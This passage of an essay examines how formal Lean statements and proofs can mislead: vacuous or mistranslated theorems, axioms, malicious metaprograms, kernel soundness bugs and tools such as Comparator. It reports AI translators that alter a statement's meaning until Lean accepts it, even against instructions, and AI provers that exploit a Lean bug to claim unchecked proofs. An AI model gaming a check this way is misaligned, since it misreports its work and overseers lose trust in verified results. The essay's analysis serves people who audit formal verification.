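A theorem is vacuous if nothing satisfies its hypotheses. Suppose an engineer mistypes the range of the water heater's thermometer as 100 ≤ x ≤ 0. No reading is in that range, so the theorem "for every reading in range, the power is at most 80 per cent" holds for any policy, even one that always runs at full power. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a real case from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems for AI provers. An early version of one problem required a number to be the smallest period of a sequence, but stated this condition so that nothing could satisfy it. A prover could therefore derive the answer, or anything else, from the contradiction.

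A definition can also make a result trivial. Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. Suppose the engineer defines a power setting u as safe if the spare capacity 80 − u is at least 0. With natural numbers, this is true of every u, including 100, so the policy with the wrong sign, max(0, 60 + x), would pass too.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates how little it takes to change a theorem's meaning. A textbook theorem says that a continuous function on a compact set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, attains its maximum. In symbols, where K is the set,

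∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x).

If the translator forgets to require that K is not empty, the theorem is false, because an empty set contains no x. If the translator instead swaps the two quantifiers, the result is

∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x),

which is true of every function, since x can be y itself. Lean accepts all three statements as well-formed. The false one will probably come to light when nobody can prove it, but the trivial one is easy to prove, so it is more likely to go unnoticed.

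With software, an AI may verify a simpler program than the one it received. In the earlier Java example, the formula n(n + 1)/2 failed once the product grew too large. An AI asked to verify that function might copy it into Lean using whole numbers of unlimited size, which are easier to reason about, and prove only the copy correct. Running both versions on random values of n would reveal the difference almost at once, since the Java function fails for nearly all positive `int` values.

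*LeanSide* (2026) found the same tendency in a system that translates the steps of students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2 per cent) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19 per cent), which are the steps a check is meant to catch. In 12 cases, a student had made a small mistake, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes did not match. Lean rejected the faithful translation, and the system kept revising it until Lean accepted a version with the mistake corrected. It did this despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong.

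### Theorems weaker than their names

In November 2025, Harmonic's AI prover Aristotle proved a Lean statement of problem 124 on a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In the Lean community's discussion, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody first had to check that the statement was correct. The statement turned out to be weaker than the problem Erdős had in mind. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle solved the problem within hours. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this a misformalisation, but on Tao's account the mistake was already in Erdős's own wording, so even a perfect translation into Lean would have preserved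 it.

A theorem can also be weaker than a reader assumes even when its documentation is accurate. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured in 1946 that the number is at most n<sup>1 + C/log log n</sup> for some constant C. A package on Reservoir, Lean's public package registry, proves that no such constant works. According to its documentation, a benchmark problem with a similar name requires the stronger result that some point sets have at least n<sup>1 + δ</sup> such pairs, for a fixed δ > 0. In the package's theorem, the extra exponent C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Both theorems refute the conjecture, and a reader who saw only the names `erdos_unit_distance_uniform_constant_false` and `erdos_unit_distance_conjecture_false` could not tell which was stronger.

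A Lean proof may also differ from the paper published with it. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Lean check therefore supports the result but not the paper's argument.

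### How often translations go wrong

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured this with 227 statements from four university textbooks. AI systems translated each statement into Lean without proving it. The researchers accepted a translation if it compiled, meaning Lean found it well-formed, and two AI judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original. They then checked how many rejected translations were wrong.

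| System | Compiled | Accepted | Rejected and found to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 1.3% |

The agent could search Lean's library, ask a specialised model for drafts and try out its translations in Lean. Three people reviewed all 67 of its rejected translations, and at least two of them agreed that the translation was wrong in 54 cases. An expert examined 70 accepted translations and found three wrong. These figures suggest that about 30 per cent of the agent's well-formed statements differed in meaning from the textbook's.

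One of these errors concerned a theorem about functions that turn every loop in a region into a loop that can shrink to a point. The agent's version required only that, for every loop, some loop can shrink to a point. This is always true, because a loop that stays at its starting point meets the requirement.

Lean's error messages seem to be part of the cause. When GPT-5.2 could see them but had no other tools, the number of well-formed statements rose from 54 to 203, but the number the judges accepted rose only from 45 to 127. Like the system in *LeanSide*, the agent could make a statement pass Lean's checks by changing its meaning. The judges accepted 83 per cent of translations that took the agent one or two steps, but only 12 per cent of those that took 19 to 24.

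The newer models did much better, but their figures are less certain. GPT-5.2 was their only judge, and other AI models, including Opus 5.5 itself, decided which rejections were justified. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and the newer models may have seen the textbooks in training. Their true error rate is probably far below 30 per cent, but the study does not establish it.

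As translators improve, a larger share of an AI judge's rejections are wrong. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects a tenth of the good translations and wrongly accepts a tenth of the bad ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are bad, it rejects 270 bad ones and 70 good ones, so most of its rejections are right. If only 10 are bad, it rejects 9 bad ones and 99 good ones. A person checking 108 rejections to find nine errors may soon stop reading carefully.

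All these rates are for mathematics, and mostly for theorems rather than definitions. *MathAtlas* (2026) notes that earlier measures of faithfulness did not test definitions. A safety specification would probably consist largely of new definitions, so it might well have a higher error rate.

### Ways to catch a wrong statement

One remedy is back-translation, in which a model turns the formal statement back into English so that the user can compare it with the original. In *LeanSide*, 36 of the 40 unfaithful steps had errors only in the translation into Lean, so the English that came back accurately described the wrong statement, and an attentive user could have noticed the error. In three steps both translations had errors, and in one only the translation back did. Back-translation can't help if the user doesn't see the difference between "for every y there is an x" and "there is an x for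 every y".

Another approach is to translate a statement several times and prove in Lean that the versions are equivalent. Zhang and colleagues took 183 pairs of accepted translations, and automated provers showed that 113 were equivalent. The other 70 remained undecided because the proof search was limited. Two models can also misread a statement in the same way, which weakens agreement as evidence that the translations are correct.

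Software can also test a statement before anyone tries to prove it, by looking for a counterexample or a contradiction among the hypotheses. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran such tests on 13 versions of five benchmarks, with about 10,000 problems in total, many of which appear in several versions. They found 398 defects that a machine could confirm. They then repaired 20 of the faulty problems, none of which two AI provers had been able to solve. After the repairs, one prover solved three and the other solved two. They also asked GPT-5.2 to look for mismatches in meaning, which these tests can't detect. On 92 problems with known errors, it found 91 per cent of the errors, but only 24 per cent of the errors it reported were real.

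Researchers measure other methods against human review, but reviewers disagree and miss errors. Pairs of Zhang and colleagues' reviewers agreed on between 76 and 91 per cent of the translations in a random sample. The claim in one disputed translation was that any non-empty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix is a counterexample. The three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. In two other cases, Lean confirmed errors that most of the reviewers had missed.

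People therefore do best when they combine reading with attempts at proof. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a project to formalise a whole textbook, in which reviewers try to prove each statement or find a counterexample. If they find a counterexample, the statement goes back to be compared with the book. The project has catalogued 13 kinds of unfaithful translation, all from work that it had accepted and later withdrew.

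### Axioms, hostile code and bugs in the kernel

A correct statement helps only if the proof is genuine. The simplest way to get a worthless proof is to add an axiom that assumes the difficult part. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, so anyone who looks can easily detect this. In Ammanamanchi and colleagues' audit, 199 findings were of this kind, all in one benchmark. In advice on Lean proofs of open problems, Rute (2025) does not rule out an axiom that stands for an important earlier result, but thinks each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

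Lean also lets users write metaprograms, which are programs that run while Lean processes a file. Examples include tactics and code that adds new notation. An accidental bug in a metaprogram is usually harmless, because the kernel checks the proof it produces. But a malicious metaprogram could change how Lean interprets the symbols in a theorem, or interfere with the software around the kernel.

An AI prover can rely on such weaknesses without anyone intending it. Before version 4.20, a bug in Lean let one search command report success when the kernel had not checked a complete proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by trial and error to write Lean proofs, depended on this bug. They expect models trained this way to exploit any loophole that earns them a reward.

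The most serious kind of error is a soundness bug, which lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Such bugs are not especially rare. In early 2026, Agda's public bug tracker listed 74 closed reports of proofs of a contradiction and nine open ones. On 22 July, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. It exploited another soundness bug. Lean's developers received a report on 28 July and released a fix one hour later, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists three soundness bugs that AI testing had uncovered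 by September, which may include the July bugs.

As far as anyone knows, these bugs had very little effect on existing mathematics. Exploiting them takes an unusual construction that a proof written in good faith is unlikely to contain. An AI rewarded for passing the check is more of a concern, because it may try millions of such constructions.

### Comparing a proof with a trusted statement

Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean, is meant for proofs from sources that nobody trusts. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains how it works:

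1. Somebody trustworthy writes a challenge file with the theorem's statement and no proof.
2. The other party, perhaps an AI, submits a solution file with the same theorem and a proof.
3. Comparator processes the solution in a sandbox, where hostile code should not be able to do any damage, and exports the result as plain data.
4. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the two statements match exactly, including every definition they use, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
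5. One or more kernels check the exported proof.

A submission can't succeed by redefining a word in the theorem, because the definitions would no longer match. A water heater solution that changed "at most 80" to "at most 100" would fail in the fourth step, even if its proof were valid.

Comparator did not protect its users from the Collatz bug. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the official kernel could still wrongly accept the exported proof. An independent kernel called nanoda did not have that bug but had another, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. Independent kernels thus protect well against accidents, since two teams seldom make the same mistake, but less well against an attacker who finds bugs in all of them.

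Lean now comes with five kernels, and Comparator can require several of them to accept a proof. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is sound, which makes them a much stronger safeguard than another unverified kernel. The manual still lists several assumptions, including that the sandbox is secure and that the challenge file contains no human error, and better kernels don't make the second assumption any safer.

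### Proofs that nobody has read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities announced a day later that they had verified the proof and had "full confidence" in it.

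Their statement, which the Chinese news site IT之家 reprints in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), treats the theorem and its proof separately. People had to understand only the theorem, which was tiny compared with the proof they left to machines. The formal statement of the hypothesis was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. Volunteers put it in a separate file, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, which several kernels then accepted.

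Four days later, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns polytopes, the counterparts of polygons and polyhedra in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the number of edges that is always enough to get from one corner to any other. A cube has dimension d = 3, n = 6 flat sides (facets) and diameter 3. Warren Hirsch asked whether n − d edges are always enough, as they are for the cube. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its diameter was only about 5 per cent above the limit. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial f(n, d) might always be large enough. The new theorem shows that none is:

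for every polynomial f, some polytope has a diameter greater than f(n, d).

Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, adds that polytopes with only twice as many facets as dimensions are enough to show this. An online collaboration that Kalai led in 2010 had failed to settle the problem.

In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate. Nobody could confirm the result by examining an example, because the smallest polytope in the construction has about 10 to the power of 10<sup>19</sup> dimensions. Trusting the certificate seems reasonable if the formal definitions are right. If the definition of an edge left out some real edges, for example, paths would seem longer than they are, and the theorem might not be about real polytopes. A reader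 could test the definitions by proving from them that a cube has diameter 3.

The conjecture matters to computer scientists because the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems, moves from corner to corner of a polytope. The textbook version of the method cannot always be fast if some polytopes have such long paths. But Huiberts points out that real software doesn't visit only exact corners and uses tricks that the textbook version leaves out, so the theorem has little practical effect. Even a formal statement that captures exactly what mathematicians meant may not describe the software people use.

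### Auditing a rule for safe conduct

The Riemann hypothesis is about as easy to audit as a formal statement can be. It is short, and mathematicians agreed on what it meant long before anyone had a proof. Its main term, the zeta function, also appears in other theorems, so if Lean's definition were wrong, people would probably have failed to prove some well-known fact about the function. Nobody adapted the statement to suit the proof, because Mathlib already contained the statement before the proof.

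The specification for a warehouse robot has none of these advantages. Its writers have to define people, shelves, injuries and much else, usually for the first time. If they leave a term such as "harm" undefined, whoever reads the axioms has to decide what it means. There are no established theorems to test the definitions against. The specification also has to change when the company buys a new kind of shelf, so a careful review soon goes out of date. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that a complete specification of a messy real application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. Even a verified program must exchange data with databases and other unverified software, and the specification has to state what the program may assume about them.

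When Aristotle solved Erdős's problem within hours, mathematicians wondered what was wrong with the statement. But a company pleased to get a quick proof that its robot is safe has little reason to look for a mistake.

Specification writers can borrow some of the mathematicians' methods. They can describe past accidents in the specification's language and confirm that it forbids each one, then describe ordinary working days and confirm that it permits them. Testing the case of the robot that bruised a worker's arm would quickly expose a definition that counts only logged injuries. They can also have Lean prove that at least one permitted action exists, which would show that the safety theorem isn't vacuous. But a mathematician can test the definition of a polytope on a cube and a few other shapes and be fairly sure that it is right, while specification writers can test only the accidents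 that have happened or that somebody has imagined.
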